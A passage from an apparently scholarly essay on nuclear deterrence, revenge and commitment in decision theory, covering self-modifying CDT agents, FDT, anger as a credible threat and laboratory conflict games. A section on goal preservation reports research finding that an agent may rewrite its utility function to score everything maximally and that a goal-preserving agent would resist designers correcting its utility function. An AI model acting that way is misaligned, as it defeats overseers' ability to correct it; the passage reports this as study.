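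Lewis, however, finds deliberate self-corruption artificial. He thinks people would more likely try less hard to improve themselves, so that good and evil were mixed in them all along. Kavka's argument covers this case too. If a nuclear power is already corrupt enough to retaliate, reforming itself while the threat remains might be wrong.

### Is it rational to want something else?

Kavka thinks the defender has to give up some of its goodness or its rationality. MacIntosh disagrees about rationality, arguing that it is irrational to keep a preference if having a different one would better serve it. On his view, a defender that wants to minimize harm should come to want this only when it has not been attacked, and to want retaliation most of all when it has.

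At each step, the agent then follows the ordinary rule of doing what best serves its present preferences. The original defender makes the change because it will probably prevent the attack. If the attack comes anyway, a successor with v = 10 retaliates because it values retaliating at −95 and not retaliating at −100. The agent never acts against its own preferences, whereas Gauthier's retaliator had to.

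An agent can satisfy a preference by giving it up, odd as that may seem. MacIntosh considers a starker case, in which someone will give you a thing you badly want, but only if you come to want badly not to have it. He distinguishes getting what one wanted from enjoying it. A person who makes a will wants his family to have the money after his death, though he won't be alive to enjoy that. His preference is about what happens to the family, so he can rationally act on it. Similarly, the original defender wants no attack, and it gets this whether or not its successor still has all the same preferences.

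On the account so far, the defender might need a hypnotist or a pill to make the change. In his later paper, MacIntosh suggests that a fully rational agent would need neither. Its desires would change automatically once it saw that having different ones would better serve its present aims, much as people come to want the means to their ends and revise their beliefs when they get new evidence.

These comparisons are not very convincing. Someone who comes to want a means still has the end that makes it worth wanting, whereas the defender has to replace part of its end. Evidence bears on whether a belief is true, but the usefulness of wanting revenge doesn't seem to bear on whether revenge is worth having. MacIntosh can reply that, on the view he shares with Gauthier, an end is worth having only because somebody wants it. Even then, it wouldn't follow that the usefulness of a desire can alone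 bring someone to have it. An agent that can edit itself doesn't need to settle this, because it can give itself the desire directly.

Lewis worried instead that an implanted desire might not fit with the agent's other desires. For an agent with a single utility function, this could mean that the new desire is too weak. With v = 3, total utility still favours holding back, but once v is above 5 it favours retaliating. The successor then has no desires outside its utility function to consult.

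The objection has more force against people. A commander who had acquired a craving for revenge might still believe that killing the enemy's subjects was pointless and wish he did not crave it. He could hesitate, or try to get rid of the craving, and an attacker might count on that. MacIntosh therefore wants the defender to revise its whole set of preferences so that nothing ranks above retaliation after an attack, and everything else stays as it was. This answers Lewis's point, but it requires a thorough and precise change of character, which Kavka's re-education programme seems unlikely to produce.

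### When an agent would alter its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it could expect to achieve more of them if its future self still pursued them. This seems to count against implanting a desire for revenge. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when the argument holds.

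At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and picks the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They compare three ways an agent could evaluate these two choices.

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It does best by adopting one that gives every situation the highest possible score. In their example, an agent built to win at chess finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function, and afterwards it has no reason to play well.
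- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts its later acts as if it had not changed itself. It is indifferent between changing and staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, and it foresees how the change would affect what it does later. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, it makes only changes that leave its later acts just as good by its original goals.

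In the deterrence example, a hedonistic defender would make itself delighted with every outcome, including the destruction of its cities. The attacker would have nothing to fear, and the defender would end up with −100 by its original values. An ignorant defender might or might not give itself a desire for revenge, since it would not see that the desire affected whether it retaliated.

The theorem appears to imply that the realistic defender, the one that resembles a foresighted CDT agent, would not give itself the desire for revenge, but the proof assumes that what the agent observes next does not depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals are protected to some degree. In the example, an attack would have to be equally likely whether or not the defender had changed. If the attack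 were certain, a desire for revenge would lower the defender's payoff from −100 to −105, and a realistic defender would refuse it.

This assumption fails if the attacker can see the change. The defender still judges by its present goals, but it now compares 0 with −100, so it does better by those goals if it changes them. Omohundro allowed for this, noting that an agent might add a term for costly revenge to its utility function if it could convince an opponent that the term was there. The theorem and the case for rewiring therefore evaluate a change in the same way, but they differ in whether they assume an observer who can still be deterred.

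### A new decision rule

A CDT agent can also keep its goals and change its decision rule. CDT evaluates the choice of a decision rule like any other act, by its effects, and gives no extra weight to remaining a CDT agent. An agent convinced by CDT can therefore have reason to stop using it, since visibly adopting a rule under which it retaliates protects it as well as a machine that retaliates automatically would.

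*Son of CDT*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a parallel case in which a CDT agent can write the code of a new agent. If it expects the new agent to face Newcomb's problem, it will give that agent a decision rule other than CDT.

The 2014 LessWrong post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* predicts that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. Its example involves cooperation rather than revenge. Each of two players holds a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player, and must decide whether to give it away. If p is the probability that the other player gives, then keeping the token is worth 300p + 100(1 − p) and giving it away is worth 200p, which is always $100 less. A CDT agent therefore keeps its token even when the other player is an exact copy of itself, so each gets $100 when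 both could have had $200.

A change of decision rule can cover promises and cooperation as well as threats. If the agent changes its rule before anyone copies it, the copy has the new rule too, and both give. A desire for revenge would not have helped, because nobody has been attacked. It also would not lead Gauthier's farmer to return his neighbour's help with the harvest.

One commenter on the post objected that CDT gives the right answer whenever others can't read the agent's mind, and that mind reading is uncommon. The post's author thinks that knowledge of how people decide leaks out all the time, for example when they quickly judge each other's trustworthiness. Whether the objection holds for a defender depends on its opponent. An attacker that has studied how the defender chooses can know that it won't retaliate without reading its mind.

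### Threats that nobody foresaw

A defender could write its new rule as a list of attacks and responses, but the list would fail against any attack it left out. Suppose the list covers missiles, and the attacker instead does 100 worth of damage by disabling the power grid. The successor would have no instruction for this, so it would fall back on its old way of choosing and do nothing.

The defender could avoid this with a general rule, instructing its successor to do, in any situation, what the defender would have bound it to do if it had thought of that situation at the time of the change. After the attack on the grid, the successor would work out which response the defender would have most wanted an attacker to expect. Expecting retaliation would have led to a payoff of 0 for the defender and expecting restraint to −100, so the successor retaliates, even though the defender never mentioned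 power grids.

Under the same instruction, the successor holds back if the attacker was cut off from all news and so could never have learned of the change, because a plan to retaliate would have led to −105 and a plan to hold back to −100. A simple desire for revenge would make it retaliate whether or not the attacker could have learned of the change.

Commenters on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* discussed how much an agent would have to work out beforehand. One described an agent that rewrites its code before the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads it and fills the boxes. The agent then takes only one box, as its new code directs. Another replied that an agent may get no chance to rewrite itself first, let alone compute the right answer for every scenario. That commenter preferred updateless decision theory (UDT), under which the agent asks which overall strategy would have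 been best and does what that strategy says to do in the present case.

Another commenter thought this would require working out the whole strategy at once, because somebody might reward a combination of responses to different problems. The defender of UDT answered that the agent only needs to work out what the best strategy would have it do now. A CDT agent that adopted a general rule of this kind would have the same advantage from the moment it changed. It would need to rewrite itself only once, without listing the problems it would face.

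General rules are harder to predict, though. For a new kind of attack, the successor and the attacker must each work out what the best plan would have been, and they may disagree. If the attacker wrongly concludes that disabling the grid falls below the threshold for retaliation, deterrence fails and the defender gets −105.

A reply under the same post points out that an agent uses its current decision theory to predict which changes would be improvements, and that agents starting with different theories may end up with different ones. A CDT agent gives no weight to predictions that others made before the change, and according to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), this leaves even its successor open to some kinds of blackmail.

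### Why the successor would not change back

After an attack, the defender's original preferences would favor undoing the modification, since holding back would save it 5. But a successor that desires revenge no longer has those preferences. By the preferences it has when it decides, a successor with v = 10 values retaliation at −95, and removing the desire and then holding back at −100. MacIntosh uses this to answer Vorobej's objection, which worked against Gauthier's dispositions because they left the agent's underlying preferences unchanged.

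The theorem about realistic agents now helps the defender. After the attack nobody is left to deter, so the successor would not affect what others do by changing its goals again, and it keeps the goals it has. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly specified utility function. For the same reason, a defender that had chosen the wrong desire, or made it too strong, could not rely on its successor to let anyone fix it.

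The successor might still change its preferences if someone gave it a reason to. In MacIntosh's example, a paternalist who cares about the successor's character won't let it retaliate, but promises to retaliate on its behalf if it comes to prefer that there be no further harm. The successor should accept, because this is the only way to get its revenge. An attacker with missiles in reserve could not make the same offer, since it wouldn't retaliate against itself, but it could threaten enough further damage to deter a successor whose v was small.

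MacIntosh also thinks the commitment lapses if the successor discovers that its threat could never have made the attack less likely. One explanation he offers is Hume's view that a desire resting on a factual mistake should disappear when the mistake is discovered. The other is that the successor wants revenge only on attackers that its threat had some chance of influencing. Either way, the defender avoids a useless loss of 5 against an attacker it could not have deterred. But an attacker that knew about the exception would try to look as if nothing could have influenced it, and if it could do this convincingly, the threat would not deter it.

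With a new decision rule, the successor still prefers holding back to retaliating, so the rule has to stop it from reconsidering. The successor must keep judging plans from the standpoint of the time before the attack.

Functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of TDT, has this kind of stability built in. Like a TDT agent, an FDT agent chooses as if its choice also determined what others predict it will do. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an FDT agent called Fiona, who has received a blackmailer's letter demanding $1,000. The blackmailer chose her by predicting that she would pay. Fiona associates paying with losing $1,000 and refusing with never having received the letter, so she refuses, even though she is holding it.

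According to the paper, Fiona would not want to switch to CDT for a moment and pay, because she reasons that if FDT agents were the sort to do this, blackmailers would target them more often. The paper describes FDT as stable in this sense in all problems that are fair to the agent, as far as its authors know. A successor that applied the same reasoning to an attack would associate retaliating with never having been attacked. A CDT agent would see this as a refusal to accept what has happened, but it could still choose such a successor, because what matters to it beforehand is that the attacker expects the successor to reason this way.

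### Choosing between the changes

| | Reflex | Desire for revenge | New decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Attacks that set off the trigger | Anything the successor sees as an attack | Threats, promises and cooperation |
| What the attacker has to check | The trigger and its link to the weapons | Whether the desire outweighs the cost of retaliating | How the rule applies to this attack |
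| After deterrence has failed | The defender would like to disable it | The successor wants to keep it | The successor keeps to the earlier plan |
| How it is likely to go wrong | It responds to a false alarm | The successor strikes on doubtful evidence or welcomes a war | The successor and the attacker disagree about what the rule requires |

A simple reflex is the easiest to show to an attacker, because an inspector can trace the connection between a sensor and a launcher without understanding the defender's mind. Preferences are harder to inspect, although people often reveal theirs by what they do, and anger may be partly a way of showing them. If the defender is a computer program, the attacker could in principle read its code, but would have to be sure that this was the code in use and that no hidden device would later restore the old version. The defender has some reason to hide such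 a device, since it would leave the defender 5 better off if deterrence failed, and the attacker knows this.

The three successors also respond differently to a report of an attack that may be false. Suppose that striking a country that had not attacked would start a war and leave the defender with −105. A reflex connected to the warning system retaliates regardless. A successor with a desire to punish real attackers takes the doubt into account. If w is its probability that the report is true, it strikes only if

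w > 105 / (100 + v)

With v = 10 the successor has to be more than about 95 per cent sure, while with v = 50 anything above 70 per cent is enough. A stronger desire protects the defender better against an attacker that tries to make retaliation worse for the defender, but it also makes the successor readier to start a war by mistake. An agent with a new decision rule can plan for false alarms, for instance by waiting until the missiles have landed, if enough of its weapons would survive.

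What the defender changes will often depend on how much time it has. Re-education takes years, and so does convincing an opponent that one's character has changed. A human defender who expected missiles at any second could at best set off a mechanism prepared in advance, or take something like the drug in Parfit's robbery. An agent that can edit its own code might need no longer to raise v from 0 to 10 than to connect a trigger. The slow part would be proving to the attacker that it had done so. If the agent has time to prepare for opponents it has not yet met, a general rule is more useful to it than a reflex, because it doesn't know what they will threaten.

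## Anger and the taste for revenge as commitments already in place

Most people would want to strike back at someone who had just destroyed their city, without needing a pill or re-education to make them want it. If the defender in the example already places a value v above 5 on having struck back, it will retaliate because it prefers to. It doesn't need to modify itself when it hears that missiles may be coming, and only needs the attacker to know about this preference. The LessWrong commenter who wondered why an agent would become a RevengeBot at the last moment had in mind an agent without this desire, but a human leader may have had it to some degree all along.

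### Anger as a guarantee

Schelling's reasoning about burnt bridges also applies to bad tempers. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes a house seller who answers a low offer with rage, insists on the list price and slams the door when the buyer quibbles. A calm seller would accept a reasonable offer rather than lose the sale, and the buyer knows it. An enraged seller might really lose the sale, so the buyer may decide to pay more.

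The economist Jack Hirshleifer developed this idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Anger can make people carry out threats, and gratitude can make them keep promises, even when they would be better off not doing so. Hirshleifer distinguished these passions, which respond to what someone has done, from lasting affection or ill will towards that person. Ill will alone would be a poor deterrent, because a defender that hated the attacker would want to hurt it whether or not it attacked.

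Another economist, Robert Frank, made a fuller case in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts that the book opens with a massacre in the Hatfield-McCoy feud that gained the killers nothing and brought revenge on them. Frank argues that taking revenge can leave people worse off even though they benefit when others expect them to take it.

Collins, in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, separates two arguments in Frank's book. The first is that anger counteracts impatience. Punishing a cheat may benefit the punisher later through reputation, but people give too much weight to the present, and anger pushes them to punish anyway. Collins grants that this explanation might not be true. Even if it is, it depends on reputation, which may be worth little to a defender after a devastating attack.

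The second argument is that anger deters others only if they can see it and calm people can't easily imitate it. Frank argues that emotions work as signals because they are hard to fake. If anyone could fake them, people would stop paying attention to them.

Reed and DeScioli tested part of this with an online bargaining game in which a proposer offered a split of one dollar and a responder could accept it or destroy the dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer read a demand for either 50 or 70 per cent and watched a short video of the responder, who looked either angry or neutral. Proposers offered more to angry responders when the demand was for 70 per cent, but the expression made no difference when it was for 50. People often reject offers below half, so the demand for 50 per cent was already believable.

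However, the responder was an actress, so the experiment shows both that people treat an angry face as evidence of what someone will do and that a trained person can produce one on request. Frank's argument can still hold despite some successful fakes if they are rare enough. Political leaders have more reason than most to fake anger. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think nobody could restrain him when he was angry, with his hand on the nuclear button. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) tell this story in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* and add that the strategy did not appear to work.

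In *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), the philosophers Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel criticise Frank's game theory. They think it commits him to a version of "constrained maximization", Gauthier's theory of commitment, and they regard the criticism of that theory as devastating. This is a serious problem for Frank if the angry person would still, on balance, prefer to hold back. But if anger makes the person prefer to retaliate, and lasts until the missiles are launched, ordinary decision theory explains the retaliation well enough.

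### How a costly taste for revenge could spread

A defender that gives up 5 for useless revenge ends up worse off than one that doesn't, so one might expect natural selection to remove the taste for it. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study such questions, now usually called the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, individuals act on their own preferences, but each kind of preference spreads at a rate that depends only on material payoffs, which leave out any pleasure in revenge.

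Suppose a population contains vengeful and calm defenders, each of whom meets one attacker. The material payoffs are the example's original payoffs.

| | Attackers can see who is vengeful | Attackers can't see, and fewer than 1 in 11 are vengeful | Attackers can't see, and more than 1 in 11 are vengeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vengeful defender | 0 | −105 | 0 |
| Calm defender | −100 | −100 | 0 |

When attackers can see who is vengeful, they strike only the calm, and vengeful preferences take over the population. When they can't see this, they decide based on how common vengeful defenders are. If there are too few, attackers strike everyone, and the vengeful do worse than the calm by 5. If there are enough, attackers strike nobody, and the calm do just as well as the vengeful because the vengeful protect them too.

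This last kind of peace is fragile. Suppose that one attacker in a hundred is reckless and strikes regardless of what it expects. Vengeful defenders then average −1.05 and calm ones −1. The vengeful are always at this slight disadvantage, so their share shrinks until it drops below 1/11. After that, every attacker strikes, and the remaining vengeful defenders disappear faster.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved general results about this in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), for players randomly paired from a single population. If players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient in material terms. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, so preferences that depart from those payoffs bring no lasting advantage. In the deterrence example, peace is a Nash equilibrium, though not a subgame perfect one, so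 a condition of this kind would not rule it out, and only the reckless attackers undermine it.

Real attackers probably see something in between. Let s be the chance that an attacker recognises which kind of defender it faces. While vengeful defenders are rare, an attacker that can't tell will strike, so a vengeful defender gets −105 × (1 − s) and a calm one gets −100. The vengeful do better if s is above about 4.8 per cent, the same threshold as for a free binding against an attack that is certain to come. Once more than 1 in 11 defenders are vengeful, a far smaller chance of recognition keeps them ahead, because attackers that can't tell no longer strike and those that can tell attack only the calm.

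A defender might also look vengeful but hold back after an attack. With one reckless attacker in a hundred, such a mimic has an average payoff of −1, and a truly vengeful defender −1.05. Mimics therefore spread until fewer than 1 in 11 of those who look vengeful really are, and looking vengeful no longer deters anyone. But if keeping up the pretence lowers a mimic's payoff by more than 0.05, mimics do worse than the vengeful and the sign stays reliable. So the signs Frank has in mind need not be very hard to fake if attacks are rare. If half of all attackers struck regardless, the pretence would have to lower the payoff by more than 2.5 for the sign to stay reliable.

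These numbers apply to inherited types competing over many generations. A calm government that expects to be attacked if it looks calm would accept a loss of up to 99 to fake anger convincingly, so an attacker has more reason to distrust a government's anger than a neighbour's.

### Threats and anger in the laboratory

In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) studied a game much like the example. In one version, the first player can share, which gives $7 to the first player and $13 to the second, or grab, which gives $17 and $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would always accept.

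In their theory, anger comes from frustration, the gap between what a player expected to get and the most they can still get. A frustrated player gives the other's payoff a negative weight, equal in size to the frustration multiplied by θ, the player's sensitivity to anger. A second player who expected the first to share has a frustration of 13 − 3 = 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing is worth 0, so the player punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. A player who expected the grab feels no frustration and accepts, however high θ is.

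Making a threat can therefore make it credible. If the second player threatens to punish and thinks the first player believes the threat, the second player expects to get $13 and will be angrier if the first player grabs anyway.

Dufwenberg and colleagues ran the experiment with 294 participants at Virginia Tech, who played 20 rounds and were paid for one of them. The second player could send a message in half the sessions. Sharing rose from 41 per cent without messages to 58 per cent with them. In the simple form of the game, first players shared 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. When first players grabbed, second players punished them 43 per cent of the time if they had made a threat and 18 per cent if they had not.

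This does not quite show that making a threat causes people to carry it out, because the players chose their own messages and the more vengeful ones may have made more threats. Allowing messages left the overall rate of punishment unchanged at about 30 per cent. Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that the two groups are hard to compare, since second players can punish only when the first player has grabbed. They also asked players beforehand how likely they were to punish. In the simple game, the average answer was 38 per cent when messages were not possible and 45 per cent when they were.

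An earlier experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) found little follow-through on threats, but it had too few cases to settle much. Only five of its threats could have been carried out, and one was, according to *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), a preliminary draft of the same study.

Punishment was much less common when it cost more. Without messages, 65 per cent of second players in the simple game punished when it cost them $1, but only 8 per cent did when it cost $5. Part of this difference may be due to the splits they were responding to, since the $1 punishment followed a more unequal split ($19 to $1) than the $5 punishment did ($15 to $5). First players seem to have anticipated the difference, since 68 per cent of them shared when punishment cost $1 and 8 per cent when it cost $5. In both cases, the more common choice earned more on average. When punishment cost $1,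 grabbing earned about $6.60 and sharing $9. When it cost $5, grabbing earned about $13.75 and sharing $5.

The theory also implies, oddly, that a defender certain that missiles are about to arrive will not be angry enough to retaliate, because an attack it fully expects can't frustrate it. A defender that still thinks its threat will work would be furious. It is hard to believe that people would stay calm about losing their cities because they had expected it, but resignation does sometimes replace anger, and an attacker might hope for this after a long crisis.

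### Fear as a reason to strike first

The attackers discussed so far wanted something, but people also strike first out of fear, when they have nothing to gain. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game to show this in *Preemptive strike*. Two strangers each have some money and a button. Pressing the button costs a player a little money, takes much more from the other player and disables the other player's button. If neither presses, both keep all their money.

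In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) report that nearly half the participants attacked when both players had an attack button, but only 1 of 26 did when the opponent had none. They conclude that the attackers acted out of fear, not spite. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a later experiment with 176 participants and reaches the same conclusion.

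Mifune and colleagues then had 399 students play the game alone or in groups of three, with 50 observations in each of four conditions. Each player started with 500 yen. An attack cost each person on the attacking side 100 yen and each person on the other side 400. About 40 per cent of lone players attacked another lone player. The rate was similar for lone players facing groups and for groups facing groups, but about twice as high for groups facing a lone player. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to fear groups more. They suggest that the groups may have wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic.

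The players had some reason to fear an attack. Suppose the opponent presses with probability a, and each side is equally likely to be faster if both press. Pressing is then worth 400 − 150a yen and not pressing 500 − 400a, so pressing is better if a is above 40 per cent. Almost exactly that share of individuals pressed when they played each other. Anyone who guessed the attack rate correctly would have been close to indifferent, even though nobody wanted the other player's money.

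In these games, the ability to hurt the other side invited attack. A weapon worked only if its owner used it first, so a player who attacked first was safe, and the victim had no way to threaten retaliation.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, extended the idea to many rounds. Two players accumulate earnings, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other, who loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike. They used four versions of the game to try to separate spite, the fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust could considerably reduce the hostility. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, report that fear led up to 80 per cent of participants to strike.

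Abbink, Dong and Huang added retaliation to this game. In each of twelve rounds, players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy a "rocket" for one dollar. A player with more rockets than the other could strike safely for $1.50. If both had the same number, a strike destroyed both players. If a player with fewer rockets tried to strike, only that player was destroyed. In one version, one player began with half a rocket, so the two could never have the same number.

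Strikes increased dramatically in that version, probably because the stronger side could now strike without fear, while a striker with an equal arsenal was certain to destroy itself. This is good evidence that people will hold back from an attack if they know that retaliation will follow. It is not evidence about whether they would believe a threat to retaliate, because no victim had to choose retaliation. The computer carried it out as a reflex, in the sense used earlier, that nobody could disable.

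Players also struck much less often when they could not see how many rockets the other had. This is consistent with the requirement that a commitment be visible, because everyone knew the rules under which retaliation would follow. They were unsure only whether the other side was strong enough to retaliate, and a mistake would have been ruinous. This kind of uncertainty can protect a defender, as the attacker's doubt did in the original example.

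Spite may not be so rare. In *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, Jeon and Mago (2026) review experiments in which people can pay to destroy someone else's earnings for no material benefit, and find that they frequently do. If some people enjoy doing harm, threats of useless retaliation are easier to believe, but some attackers are also harder to deter. Suppose that hurting the defender is worth an extra 40 to the attacker whether or not the defender strikes back. Attacking is then worth 50 − 110p, where p is the chance of retaliation, so p has to exceed 45 per cent, instead of 9 per cent, to prevent the attack.

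### Revenge after a nuclear attack

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi think the desire for revenge solves the problem of the useless second strike. Their article is theoretical and reports no experiment. They distinguish revenge from negative reciprocity, which is punishment in proportion to the harm, driven by anger and meant to change how the other side behaves. Revenge comes from hatred, is often out of all proportion and aims to make the enemy suffer. After a devastating attack there may be no relationship left to improve, so only revenge provides a motive to retaliate.

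They argue that natural selection gave people the desire for revenge because it deterred enemies, although people who take revenge usually have the satisfaction in mind, not deterrence. Everyone recognises this desire in others, so an attacker will expect a second strike even if it can achieve nothing. On this view, they say, devices that make retaliation automatic look "redundant and unnecessary".

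That is probably too strong. McDermott and colleagues say that few people doubt there would be retaliation, but they do not measure what potential attackers believe. An attacker might expect the surviving leaders to be in shock, to fear another salvo or to recoil from killing millions of people who had no part in the attack. But the example needs only a weaker claim, because the attacker stays away if it sees even a 10 per cent chance that the defender's leaders would want revenge badly enough to retaliate. Pauly and McDermott make a similar point about nuclear brinkmanship. Carrying out a nuclear threat is irrational if massive retaliation will follow, but a leader acting on emotion might do it anyway, while still in control of the weapons.

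We can't estimate that chance from laboratory experiments. The students who took part risked a few dollars or a few hundred yen, and those who punished could hurt only the person who had wronged them. A leader after a nuclear attack would have lost far more and might want revenge much more, but could also lose whatever was left by retaliating. Students punished less often when it meant giving up $5 instead of $1, and nobody knows whether the greater anger or the greater danger would matter more in a war. The students also decided alone or in small groups, whereas a nuclear launch may depend on several people who do not all share the leader's anger.

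The desire for revenge is also weaker when the victims are foreigners. A defender might put v at 50 for its own cities and at 2 for an ally's, and so would not retaliate on the ally's behalf. McDermott and colleagues suggest that this is one reason states station small groups of their own people in allied countries. These groups could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would arouse the anger that makes retaliation believable. Revenge also needs a target, so it will not deter a terrorist group that can disperse or move across borders, and trying to retaliate against one may only fuel the conflict.

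A CDT agent that modifies itself can choose how much it wants revenge, but a country has to rely on whatever temper its leader has, which may be too mild to deter an attack or fierce enough to start a war over a false report. Leaders also change, so an attacker deterred by one president can wait for the next.

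## Attackers who predicted the defender before it changed itself

An attacker may decide whether to strike using a forecast based on old information. Suppose it stole a complete copy of the defender last year, when the defender was still an ordinary CDT agent. It has studied the copy to predict how the defender will respond to an attack, and it won't look at the defender again. It will attack unless it expects retaliation. The defender learns all this today, before any missiles have been launched and with plenty of time to modify itself.

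A good forecaster could also run its copy of the defender forward to see whether the defender would rewire itself on hearing of the danger. If defenders of this kind did rewire themselves, the attacker would have foreseen it and would not attack. A CDT agent can accept all this and still not rewire itself, because nothing it does now can change what the attacker learned from the copy.

### Newcomb's problem again

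The agent reasons in the same way in Newcomb's problem, where one box holds $1,000 and a predictor has put $1 million in a second, closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Let f be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000f dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000,000f + 1,000. CDT uses the same f for both options, so the expected value of taking both is always $1,000 higher. But in the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, so agents who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average and agents who take both get $11,000.

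Critics of CDT object that its followers win less in Newcomb's problem than people who take one box. The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, so the winnings don't show that taking one box is rational. A CDT agent that hears about the game early enough can still get the larger prize by binding itself to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) considers a case where the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. The agent can still bind itself, but CDT gives it no reason to, and it gets only $1,000. The defender is in the same position when an attacker has already predicted its behavior from last year's copy.

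### A forecast that is 95 per cent accurate

Suppose that the attacker's forecast is correct 95 per cent of the time, whichever kind of defender it faces.

| | Attacker forecasts retaliation and stays away | Attacker forecasts no retaliation and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defender would retaliate | 0 (95 per cent) | −105 (5 per cent) |
| Defender would hold back | 0 (5 per cent) | −100 (95 per cent) |

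A defender disposed to retaliate has an expected payoff of 0.05 × (−105) = −5.25, while one disposed to hold back has an expected payoff of 0.95 × (−100) = −95. Being disposed to retaliate is therefore better by almost 90.

A CDT agent deciding today whether to rewire itself uses the same probability of attack, a, for both options, rather than comparing the two numbers above. Rewiring is then worth −105a and not rewiring −100a. Since the agent knows that it was a CDT agent when the attacker copied it, it might put a at 0.95, which makes rewiring worth −99.75 and not rewiring −95, so it doesn't rewire. If the attack comes, retaliating is worth −105 and holding back −100, so it holds back, and the forecaster has predicted both decisions correctly.

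The forecast need not be nearly this accurate for a disposition to retaliate to benefit the defender. With accuracy r, a retaliator expects −105(1 − r) and a non-retaliator −100r, so retaliators do better once r exceeds 105/205, or about 51 per cent. This assumes that the attacker follows the forecast, which would be unwise at such low accuracy. If an attacker initially thought the two kinds of defender equally likely and then received a forecast of no retaliation, it would expect 10 − 110(1 − r) from attacking. That is 4.5 when r is 95 per cent, but it is negative when r is below about 91 per cent, when the attacker would do better to attack nobody, so the defender's difficulty is mainly with accurate forecasters.

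### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A CDT agent that modifies itself before other attackers predict it is still exposed to those who predicted it before the change. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* specifies which successor such an agent would choose at a time t. From then on, this successor, often called son-of-CDT, does whatever would have been best according to the causal effects that the agent could foresee at t. It does well against predictors whose information comes from after t, but no better than the original agent against those whose information comes from before t.

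Suppose that the defender rewires itself on Monday.

| What the attacker's forecast rests on | Can Monday's change affect it? | What the successor does if attacked |
|---|---|---|
| An inspection on Tuesday | Yes | Retaliates |
| A copy made on Sunday | No | Holds back |
| Sunday's copy, with a 10 per cent chance of an inspection on Tuesday | Perhaps | Retaliates |

What the defender did on Monday can't affect a forecast based on Sunday's copy, even if the attacker doesn't open that copy until Friday and doesn't attack until ten years later. The successor would therefore honour no commitment to retaliate against that attacker.

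The bottom row shows that the gap is narrower than it first seems. An attacker that may look again is one that the defender can still influence. A 10 per cent chance of preventing the attack is about twice what a free binding needs to be worthwhile, as the calculation for an imminent attack showed. To exploit the gap, an attacker would have to be almost certain not to update its forecast, and the defender would have to know this. (An attacker might arrange it on purpose, by dismissing its spies once it had the copy.)

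The same thing happens when an agent deals with copies of itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that can rewrite itself at time 1 and is copied at time 2. At time 3 the agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves, and at time 4 they play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. At time 1 a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, it won't rewrite itself at time 3, because its own rewriting would not cause the copy's. The two programs are identical, so both betray and each gets 1. The agent wants the same outcomes at both times, but by time 3 it treats the other player's behaviour as something it can no longer influence.

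### Retro Blackmail

The paper's main example of this blind spot is a case it calls Retro Blackmail. A wealthy AI system plays the stock market, and a researcher has obtained its original source code. The researcher could release a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the system then paid $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system would pay. The system knows all this, and it can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

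It would be better off as a system that rewrites itself to refuse. The researcher could predict the rewrite from the original code and would leave the system alone. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's simulation of the old code as a separate agent whose choices it can't affect. Its losses, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | The simulated system rewrites itself | The simulated system does not |
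|---|---|---|
| The real system rewrites itself to refuse | 0 | −150 |
| The real system does not | 0 | −100 |

If the simulated system rewrites itself, no virus comes, and the real one's choice makes no difference. If the simulated system doesn't, the virus comes, and a real system that has rewritten itself can't pay and loses an extra $50 million. So under CDT, rewriting can only do harm. The paper notes that a system sure that its simulation would not rewrite itself might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the change. But the two run the same program on the same information, so either both rewrite themselves and the real one loses nothing, or neither does and it loses $100 million.

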